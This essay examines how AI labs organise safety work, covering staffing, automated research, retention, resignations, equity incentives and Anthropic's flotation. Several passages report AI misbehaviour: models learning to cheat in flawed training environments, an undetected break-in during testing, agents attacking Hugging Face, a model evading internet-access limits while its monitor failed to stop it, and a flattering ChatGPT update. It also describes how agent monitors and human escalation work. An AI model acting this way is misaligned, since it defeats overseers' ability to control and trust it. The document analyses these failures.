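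The companies have a reasonable case, because much of what a safety framework requires has to happen inside systems that other teams own. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals will probably need large company-wide efforts coordinated across departments.

Anthropic's own account of its training environments gives some evidence for this. These are the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning, and a faulty one can teach the model to cheat. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for roughly a month. Specialist teams rebuilt the software and the review process while the engineers who owned the environments tested and repaired their own. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

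The owners probably knew their environments best, but they had let the faults through, and they reexamined the environments only when a company-wide freeze and a central review forced them to. So the episode supports spreading the work only if a central group also sets the standard and someone can stop production. Even with these controls, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

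The critics' case also has a weak point, because making a safety team separate does not guarantee it resources. The Superalignment team was clearly a separate unit, with its own name and a co-founder of the company as one of its leaders. The company had publicly promised it computing power, but it reportedly did not get it.

But because the team existed as a unit, its members could compare what they received with what OpenAI had promised, and tell a reporter. Once a company scatters such a team, nobody is well placed to add up the hours and chips devoted to its work. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. An outsider has little chance of finding out what an employee could not. Spreading out the safety staff was also supposed to cure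 the silos this person complained about.

The claim that distributed staff work better is most convincing for filters, monitoring and security, where the safety engineer needs daily contact with the product. It is much less convincing for long-term research, which competes with the host team's own projects, and for judging whether a model is fit to release, because an evaluator who reports to the launch manager has an obvious reason to say it is.

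An auditor can test the claim after a reorganisation by taking the list of members from the week before and checking, six months later, how much of each person's time still goes to the old work and who sets their priorities. The auditor can also ask whether anyone still has an overview of the work as a whole. OpenAI could have answered these questions in an afternoon, because only seven people were involved.

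### What ten people could achieve

Some researchers think a very small group can do a lot even in a company that cares little about safety. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), of the research group Redwood, imagines a developer in a hurry that sometimes talks about AI risk but does not take seriously the danger of a model working against its makers, although ten of its employees do. He argues that ten is "much better than zero" and that every major developer should have at least some staff like this.

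His ten people have no authority to order a stop. They keep their jobs because leaving them alone is less trouble for the company than firing them. He assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets people go ahead with what they want to do. The group can collect evidence of danger to persuade others, put protective measures in place, and do research on making models trustworthy. Anything it introduces has to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines the group with 3% of the company's computing power. Its measures must also require almost no effort from other teams, because the company will roll back a measure that makes someone else's job harder. More people who share their worries will be working outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to prepare research the ten could use.

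Commenters on the post thought this was too hopeful. One of them, drawing on experience at Google, objected that "approximately zero" useful measures avoid disrupting other people's work, since even getting information means bothering another team. The one exception this commenter allowed was checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. The commenter also thought that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably accomplish little. Another participant agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

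The commenters also disagreed about the computing budget. Ten people among a thousand researchers would be 1% of the staff, so 1% of the computing power is a natural starting point. The commenter with the Google experience then lowered this to perhaps 0.3%, because such a team does not train big models and its work matters less to the company. Another participant had argued for 3%, because some of the group's requests would be useful to the company for other reasons. The lower figures fit OpenAI's history better, since its Superalignment team reportedly got less than 3% despite a public promise.

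The disagreement is mostly about cooperation rather than the size of the budget, since the commenter who proposed 0.3% thought it was enough for useful work. Shlegeris is right that ten people are worth having if they can do something valuable without other teams' help. If every useful measure requires that help, the group depends on goodwill, and other teams may be unwilling to help in the week before a launch. The critics seem to have the better argument for a large company with complicated systems. Shlegeris has a stronger case at a smaller or more loosely run company, and he exempts Anthropic from part of the argument because he thinks many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place anyway.

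An outside auditor can find out which situation a group is in by asking its members for the last three things they needed from another team and what happened to each request, then asking the other team the same question. A group that has never asked for anything inconvenient is probably not changing much about what the lab does.

### When AI does more of the work

The assumption so far that people build the models is becoming less true at Anthropic every month. Claude already writes most of the company's merged code, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

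In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure of Claude's role in its research, using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. By the company's count, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran without human supervision.

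When a dangerous project needed forty engineers, forty people had the chance to object or delay the work. If four people can run the same project by directing AI agents, the company needs only their consent, and it can choose them. One commenter on Shlegeris's post described a "company inside the company", in which a small trusted group does the important work in secret. Ten worried employees elsewhere in the company might not know that the project existed.

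Anthropic's figures do not show that this has happened. They measure tasks, and people at the company still choose which problems to work on. The few people who make those choices have more influence than before, so a company with careful people in those positions could become safer, but the public would then depend on the character of a handful of people.

Automation also makes the headcount less reliable. Suppose the invented company cuts its technical staff from 2,000 to 500 and keeps all 60 people with safety titles. Their share rises from 3% to 12% with no new hires, and the remaining staff may be producing new models faster than before. The share of computing power used for safety work is a useful second measure. In one week that Anthropic sampled in July 2026, safety work took up about 6% of its research computing, and 12% where AI carried out the research, according to The Business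 Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called these figures conservative because, if work helped safety and capability equally, it counted the work as capability. But the figures cover only one week and depend on the company's own classification, so an auditor would want figures for every week of the year and the rules for deciding what counted as safety work.

People also have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions. A separate system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Mint reports that about 50 of these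 reach a human.

Ordinary contact between colleagues is shrinking too. One Anthropic employee described how people used to rely on each other for small favours, such as help getting a script running, which created "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster, so people ask each other less. Those favours helped engineers find out what other teams were building, as does reviewing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more. Engineers will therefore be under pressure to review less.

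Monitors may more than make up for this, because they can check far more of a company's actions than any group of colleagues ever did, but only if they are switched on in the right place and somebody looks at what they find. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that by the company's own account the earliest break-in by its models during testing happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter comes from a critic, but Anthropic's post is consistent with it. The company says in the post that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used only automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

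At a company that works like this, the auditor needs to count the people who read what the monitors escalate, as well as the 60, the 150 and the 12. If there are three, and they also have other jobs, 50 cases a week may already be too many. The auditor should also ask whether any of them can shut down a group of agents immediately, or whether they have to find a manager first.

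## Who is hired, who stays and who leaves

The people who carry out a lab's safety rules chose to work there, and the company chose them. Both choices affect what they do when a rule becomes inconvenient. In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how such choices make an organisation's people more alike over time. His attraction–selection–attrition model has three steps:

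- Attraction: people apply to organisations whose aims and character seem to suit them.
- Selection: the organisation hires the applicants who seem to fit, and its existing staff usually do the judging.
- Attrition: recruits who turn out not to fit are more likely to leave.

Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes mainly from the people in it. He also warned that a very uniform workforce may fail to notice when the organisation needs to change.

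### How a workforce can drift

A lab's workforce can become less cautious without anyone there deciding to be less careful. Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers, half of them cautious about AI and half relaxed. Each year 20% of the cautious engineers and 10% of the relaxed ones leave, and the lab replaces them with equal numbers of both kinds. The cautious share still falls, to 41% after five years and eventually to a third. If the lab's reputation then changes so that only a quarter of new recruits are cautious, the cautious share falls towards one in seven.

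The same process can make a lab more cautious. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined it earlier that year because of its safety reputation. He came from OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders did. Each such move makes Anthropic's workforce a little more cautious and OpenAI's a little less.

Coxon's description of the two companies fits this pattern. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them well, but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. This is one man's impression, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. If he is right, a lab can be full of worried people and still race, because they also believe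 their competitors won't act responsibly.

Labs may also select for similar backgrounds. In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast, according to Contrary Research. Such people may be excellent at building models but have no experience running systems whose failure could kill people. David Robinson complained about the same kind of gap at OpenAI, citing a lack of aviation and nuclear experience.

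The model probably exaggerates the differences between labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both hire most often from Google, then Meta, and that both also hire from Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, found that the labs' mix of sales, marketing and design staff has come to resemble that of the big technology companies. Someone who joins a lab to work in sales may have thought little about its views on catastrophe.

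### What the retention figures show

SignalFire's 2025 report gives the share of each company's hires who were still there after two years, counting only people hired at least two years earlier. The firm's June 2026 report does not update these rates. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's 2025 figures for engineers hired per engineer lost.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compiled it from public information in August 2026 and left out managers, executives and interns.

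| Measure | Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still employed after two years | SignalFire | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 | OODA Loop | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired per leaver | Nolan | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |

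One firm's hiring ratio for Anthropic is about eight times the other's. The two firms counted different jobs over different periods, but that may not explain so large a gap. Both rank the companies in the same order, so the ranking is safer to use than the ratios.

A lab can also have a high ratio of hires to departures because it is growing fast. Two labs of 1,000 people that each lose 100 in a year have the same departure rate, but if one hires 1,000 and the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1. Zeki puts average annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. If those averages held in 2025, Zeki's ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%. This rough calculation suggests that Anthropic keeps people better than OpenAI does, but by less than the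 ratios imply.

If a company grows 152% in a year, at least 60% of its staff at the end of that year joined during it. Newcomers then shape the company's habits much more than leavers do, and its two-year retention rate describes only people who joined when it was far smaller. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that the labs' retention is difficult to assess because they have small headcounts and short histories.

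Figures on movement between labs also favour Anthropic. In 2025, engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, according to Fortune (2025), and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. OpenAI's larger staff explains only a little of its imbalance, since it had about 1,700 employees to lose in late 2024 and Anthropic had about 950. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

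None of these figures separates safety staff from the rest, so they can't show whether a lab is losing its most cautious people. Zeki does sort people by expertise, and it found that specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined. An auditor could find out by running the same comparison for specialists in evaluation, alignment and security, ideally with the company's own staff records.

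### What rivals' offers did

Competition for researchers became extreme in the summer of 2025, when Meta was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers personally, and packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

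The startup Thinking Machines Lab had raised about $2 billion but still lost some of its founders. One left for Meta in late 2025, and three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff told reporters Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the departures. The reporters add that established labs can offer shares that employees can probably sell sooner, as well as more computing power.

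Three current and two former DeepMind staff members gave Nolan a similar mix of reasons: rivals' offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers suspect that tighter publication rules also contributed to departures. DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. The timing fits, but much else changed at DeepMind in the same period. When a lab loses researchers who insist on publishing, outsiders have a harder time learning what happens inside it.

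### Whether fear of losing staff keeps a lab honest

Some people hope the risk of losing scarce researchers will help persuade labs to keep their safety commitments. This can work only if those researchers care about the particular commitment, notice when the lab breaks it and are willing to leave over it. The lab also has to find them hard to replace.

There is some evidence that safety promises help to attract and keep people. Coxon chose Anthropic for its reputation, and Jan Leike says OpenAI's 20% compute pledge helped it keep researchers. But OpenAI got that benefit as soon as it made the pledge. A company worried about recruitment has a strong reason to make promises but a weaker one to keep them, since staff may take a year to discover a breach. OpenAI also kept growing quickly after Leike and many of his colleagues left in 2024.

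Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, in February 2026, is a better test because it was public. In the year to August, Anthropic was still the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. About half of that year came before the withdrawal, and Zeki could not count the people who decided not to apply. Still, the withdrawal doesn't seem to have seriously damaged recruitment.

Staff can also put pressure on a lab to go faster. Some DeepMind staff were frustrated about its place in the race, and a lab that pauses alone may lose ambitious engineers to one that doesn't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its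 staff. The prospectus came out in late October, after weeks of public warnings by employees of several labs, which on his reading had not persuaded Anthropic to slow down alone.

The fear of losing staff probably protects a lab's general reputation for safety better than it protects any one commitment. To look for its effect in a particular case, an auditor can ask for the papers executives saw before changing a rule and check whether anyone raised the risk of resignations. Exit interviews and declined job offers from the following six months would also help, as long as the auditor allows for share vesting dates, since many people time their departures around them.

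### How to read a resignation

A public resignation can contain first-hand evidence, a general opinion or both. The reader should ask:

- What could this person see from their job?
- What exactly do they allege?
- What did they give up, and what might they gain?
- How did the company answer?
- What evidence exists that doesn't depend on them?

A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong.

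**Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024.** Leike was an executive and the head of alignment, so he knew what his team had asked for and what it had received. He wrote that the team had been short of compute, that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so a sceptic could question his motives. But several other people confirmed the compute shortage to Fortune, so the evidence for it is not only his word. His claim about products is harder to check because it covers many decisions.

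Leike's openness was unusual. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff risked losing their shares if they would not promise to avoid criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign. A friendly farewell from someone who left before the agreements became public is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

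Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. This was an expert judgment on the subject of his job, not an allegation that OpenAI had broken a rule. He said he was leaving for the sake of his research, so listing him among people who left in protest would overstate the case against the company.

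**Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, February 2026.** *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safety guardrails at leading labs publicly quit within one week. Sharma must have seen a good deal as head of safeguards research at Anthropic, but his resignation letter named no rule, model or decision that an outsider could look up. An auditor would have to ask him what he meant. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month, but Sharma did not connect his resignation to that change.

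Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI and publicly objected to its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was specific, and anyone could check that the advertising existed. Readers can learn something from it about how OpenAI weighs revenue against its users' interests, but very little about whether the company tests models properly for dangerous capabilities.

**Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026.** Coxon had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He could see how quickly the models were improving, but he may have known much less about release decisions. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. But he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the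 pressure to race would make it skip steps in future.

The two statements are consistent, because Coxon objects to what the companies are trying to build and does not claim that Anthropic broke its own rules. His admission is mild evidence that Anthropic follows those rules, and it comes from a critic. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested and pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, a rival, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, but that does not answer his objection to the race itself.

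**David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026.** Robinson had been at OpenAI for more than three years. He had worked on its safety framework and safety reports, so he knew both what the company had promised and what it told the public. In an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he criticized a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that he mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding the faults in use and then fixing them. He argued that this almost guarantees occasional failures, and that after a bad enough one there may be no second chance.

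He supported this with two incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. In one, its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. The failures are therefore well established, but it is Robinson's interpretation that they come from the company's culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These measures might prevent similar incidents without changing the culture he described.

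Constantin also reports that OpenAI shelved a launch that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests, which is evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts launches ahead of safety. But the company's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had already left, and OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers. When a division loses several people, an auditor should look at who now does their work, even if each departure had a different cause.

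### The people who stay

Contented employees seldom publish their reasons for staying, so the public record overrepresents unhappy ones. If staff left OpenAI at the rate SignalFire found for new hires, a company of 1,700 people would lose about 300 a year. Three open letters would then represent 1% of the leavers. The rest might have left for money or family, or because they had the same worry but did not publish it.

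People who stay at a lab may still be unhappy with it. Joshua Achiam was still at OpenAI when he called the core of Robinson's critique correct. To get a fair picture, an auditor should interview randomly chosen current staff instead of relying on volunteers, and should include people who have moved from safety work to other jobs at the company.

### Whether cautious people should join

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) argues against joining a lab to do safety research, even though cautious people may seem to have a duty to apply if labs become like the people they hire. He doubts that safety researchers can invent general methods for controlling models as fast as other engineers make the models more complex. Their work also has commercial uses, because a technique that makes a model obey its makers makes it a better product. Managers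 can reassign them to projects they never signed up for. Their presence also makes the lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, win over politicians and reassure customers.

Ellen aimed much of his criticism at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at AI labs for people who want to do good. He complained that many readers click straight through to a job without seeing the organisation's warnings about the risks of such work. A staff member replied that a job at a lab, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. The organisation's guidance is that whether to take such a job depends on the person and the role.

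One commenter on the essay objected that if a careful person turns a job down, the lab will hire somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety. The commenter thought this applied even to jobs that involve making models more capable. People in those jobs may see more of what the lab is doing, and colleagues can't dismiss their worries as easily as those of someone employed to work on safety. Coxon, whose warning drew more than 115 million views, was a pretraining researcher.

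Ellen answers that the choice looks different if many people make it together. One refusal only changes who gets the job. He thinks that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would see that it might have to start restricting the work. The effect of a boycott depends on how many qualified people belong to that community. OpenAI and Anthropic both hire heavily from Google and Meta, so a boycott by a few hundred cautious researchers would hurt safety teams long before it slowed the training of new models.

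Both sides accept that people who work together come to think alike, but the commenter expects a persuasive minority to change the organisation, while Ellen expects long hours among highly paid colleagues to weaken the newcomer's judgment. A newcomer is surely more likely to change the organisation in a small company, in a senior post or alongside several allies, and much less likely to do so as one of 1,500 recruits in a year. The speedup is also a bigger drawback for someone who improves the models than for someone who tests them.

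An applicant can find out some of this before accepting. The best person to ask is whoever last held the job, who can say what they objected to and whether anything changed. It also helps to write down beforehand which events would be reasons to leave, and to give the list to a friend outside the industry, because after two years the applicant may no longer trust their own sense of what is normal. People who leave can still have influence, since outside evaluators also need people who know how a lab works.

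## How pay, promotion and deadlines affect safety work

A lab can hire careful people and still give them strong reasons to hurry. Engineers earn a salary and usually also receive equity, in the form of shares or options that vest (become theirs) in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves or loses the job early forfeits the unvested part. Anthropic pays "staff" software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Their equity can be worth far more.

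Promotion and launch dates can also lead staff to neglect safety work, even when no manager tells them to. A promotion committee can see that one engineer launched a product, but it may never notice that another spent a month finding a fault before it hurt anyone. A launch date gives a whole team a shared goal, so a person who asks for two more weeks of testing is asking a favour of everyone they work with.

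### A model of two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They showed that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks can draw effort away from the others, so an employer may do better to pay a flat salary. A simplified version with two tasks shows how this could happen at a lab.

An engineer puts effort *a* into shipping products and effort *s* into safety. The company pays *b* per unit of shipping effort and *m* per unit of safety effort, so the engineer's reward is b·a + m·s. The engineer weighs this reward against the strain of the work, which is ½a² + ½s² + k·a·s. The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. Work on one task also makes the other harder, usually because both need the same hours, and *k*, here between 0 and 1, measures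 how much.

The engineer does more safety work until another unit would cost as much as it earns. That unit earns m and costs s + k·a, so s = m − k·a. The same reasoning for shipping gives a = b − k·s. Together the two equations give:

s = (m − k·b) / (1 − k²)

With m = 1 and k = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for shipping (b) | Shipping effort (a) | Safety effort (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
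| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The company pays the same for safety work in all three rows. An auditor who examined only the rewards for safety work would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the engineer in the last row has stopped doing it.

The model assumes that the engineer knows both rewards and can choose how to divide their time, though in practice a manager makes part of that choice. The model also assumes that the two tasks compete, but some safety work makes shipping easier, such as an automated test that also catches ordinary bugs. For that work k is negative, and a launch bonus would increase safety effort. The reward m can include conscience as well as money. An engineer with an m of 1.5 would keep doing some safety work until b reached 3. Nobody seems to have measured these numbers at a real lab, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

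A company can respond by rewarding safety work more. With b at 2, raising m from 1 to 1.5 brings safety effort back to 0.67. But the company then has to measure safety work, and if it counts tests, staff will write a lot of easy ones. It can also weaken the launch bonus, which requires no new measurements. Cutting b from 2 to 1 restores safety effort to 0.67, but shipping effort falls by two-thirds, which a company racing its competitors will not want.

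The third remedy is to separate safety work from product work. Someone who does only safety work has nothing competing for their time, so their effort rises to 1. But the engineers who ship products may then do no safety work, and the specialist still needs their help.

### Launch dates and shortened tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

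OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that already exist, since a computer can run them overnight. It is weaker for unknown dangers, which a person has to discover before anyone can write an automated test for them. The report relied on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

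OpenAI described a similar problem that spring, after it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the formal evaluations and a small user trial looked good. It withdrew the update within days and said it had made the wrong call. OpenAI had given more weight to the numbers on users' reactions than to the testers' unease, which nobody had a way to score, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. This was an error in judging evidence, though, and pay may have had nothing to do with it.

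Contracts for computing power add to the pressure to launch models. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, as Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A company in this position has enough cash from investors to survive one late model, but a delay costs it much more than it would cost a company that could rent fewer chips that month.

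Labs sometimes delay a launch for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026 when it shelved one after the model failed the company's own tests. An auditor can look for less dramatic cases by comparing the original and actual launch dates of a company's last ten models and asking why any of them moved. If every delay had a commercial or technical cause, the testers may have been fitting their work into whatever time was left.

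### What it can cost to object

Suppose an engineer has $4 million in unvested equity and believes there is a 20% chance they will lose their job if they object to a launch. The expected loss is 20% of $4 million, or $800,000. The table varies these invented figures.

| Invented case | Unvested equity | Chance of losing the job | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer above | $4 million | 20% | $800,000 |
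| The same engineer, with a manager who welcomes objections | $4 million | 2% | $80,000 |
| The same engineer a year later, after some shares vest | $3 million | 20% | $600,000 |
| The same engineer, after the share price triples | $12 million | 20% | $2.4 million |

The amounts are plausible. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion in compensation expense for restricted stock units, a common form of staff equity. That averages $4.5 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The typical employee may hold much less, because a few large awards can raise an average. Accounting expense also differs from market value.

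The last row of the table also has a real example. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, to sell shares at $25.91 each. By November the public was paying $83 a share. An employee whose unvested shares followed that price could lose about three times as much money by objecting as they could have seven months earlier, although the company had not changed any rule about dissent.

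The 20% is harder to check because it is mostly the engineer's own estimate. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026, many of their former colleagues probably raised their estimates, even if they believed the company's explanation. The expected loss also leaves out how much the money matters to the person. An engineer with a large mortgage and no savings may fear a 20% chance of losing $4 million far more than a certain loss of $800,000.

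An objection can also lower the share price. If it delays a launch and the price falls by 1%, an engineer with $4 million in vested shares and $4 million in unvested ones loses $80,000, a tenth of the expected loss from dismissal. But colleagues' shares lose 1% of their value too. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion in June 2026, after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them, so a 1% fall would cost the holders about $1 billion in total. Few colleagues would complain openly, but the person who caused the delay might find it harder to get help with the next project.

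Owning shares can give employees a financial reason to unite behind their chief executive. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, they were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, so money was probably one of their motives.

A company could remove most of the cost of objecting by letting equity keep vesting for a year or two after it dismisses someone who recently raised a safety concern. Some employees who expected to lose their jobs for other reasons might then invent a concern. The company could ask someone outside the employee's chain of command to decide whether the concern was raised in good faith.

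### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements went further, because departing staff who refused to sign risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that those who signed promised never to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and could not disclose that this promise existed. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the share sales it organised. This could have left them with no practical way to sell their shares, which did not trade on a stock exchange.

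Under ordinary vesting, an employee who objects risks only their unvested shares. Once they resign, they have no more shares to lose and can speak freely. Under OpenAI's terms, former employees could still lose shares after resigning. Those who had worked there longest had the most to lose, and they probably also knew the most.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign a long document without reading every clause. But the documents do show that the power did not come only from a junior lawyer's additions to the exit papers.

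OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the clause from its standard papers. A threat like this works by keeping people quiet, and people who stay quiet give the company no reason to take their shares, so it could have worked even if the company never carried it out, as may well be true.

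An auditor should ask for the equity plan and the rules on who can join a share sale, as well as the employment contract and exit papers. Even if the contract doesn't restrict speech, another document may let the company punish employees for speaking.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing holders, whom WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies as the seven founders, sold nearly $2 billion of the shares. WGCU also reports that the company planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total above $107 billion. The banks that managed the offering later bought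 another 147 million shares, worth about $12 billion at the offer price.

The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the market value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28, though part of the apparent fall may come from leaving out shares not yet issued.

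Employees can't sell all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes three stages:

- On the first trading day, staff could sell 10% of their shares.
- They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026, early in 2027.
- After that, most of them have to use a trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around each quarter's results, and many then have to wait 60 days before the first sale.

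These terms vary by holder. The founders generally have to wait until the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results or 365 days pass, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings about six months earlier.

The trading plans could help safety a little. An engineer who learns in April that a model has failed a test cannot sell shares before the public finds out, so they have less to gain from hiding the result for a few weeks. An adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that the plans also let executives share sensitive information with staff more freely. But employees remain exposed to the share price for months after they decide to sell, which gives them a financial reason to hope that nobody delays a launch during that time.

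Anthropic is unusually frank in its prospectus about the conflict between speed and caution. In a passage Mills quotes, the company warns that the pursuit of better models could make capabilities "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that new models could also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also acknowledges concern within the company about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

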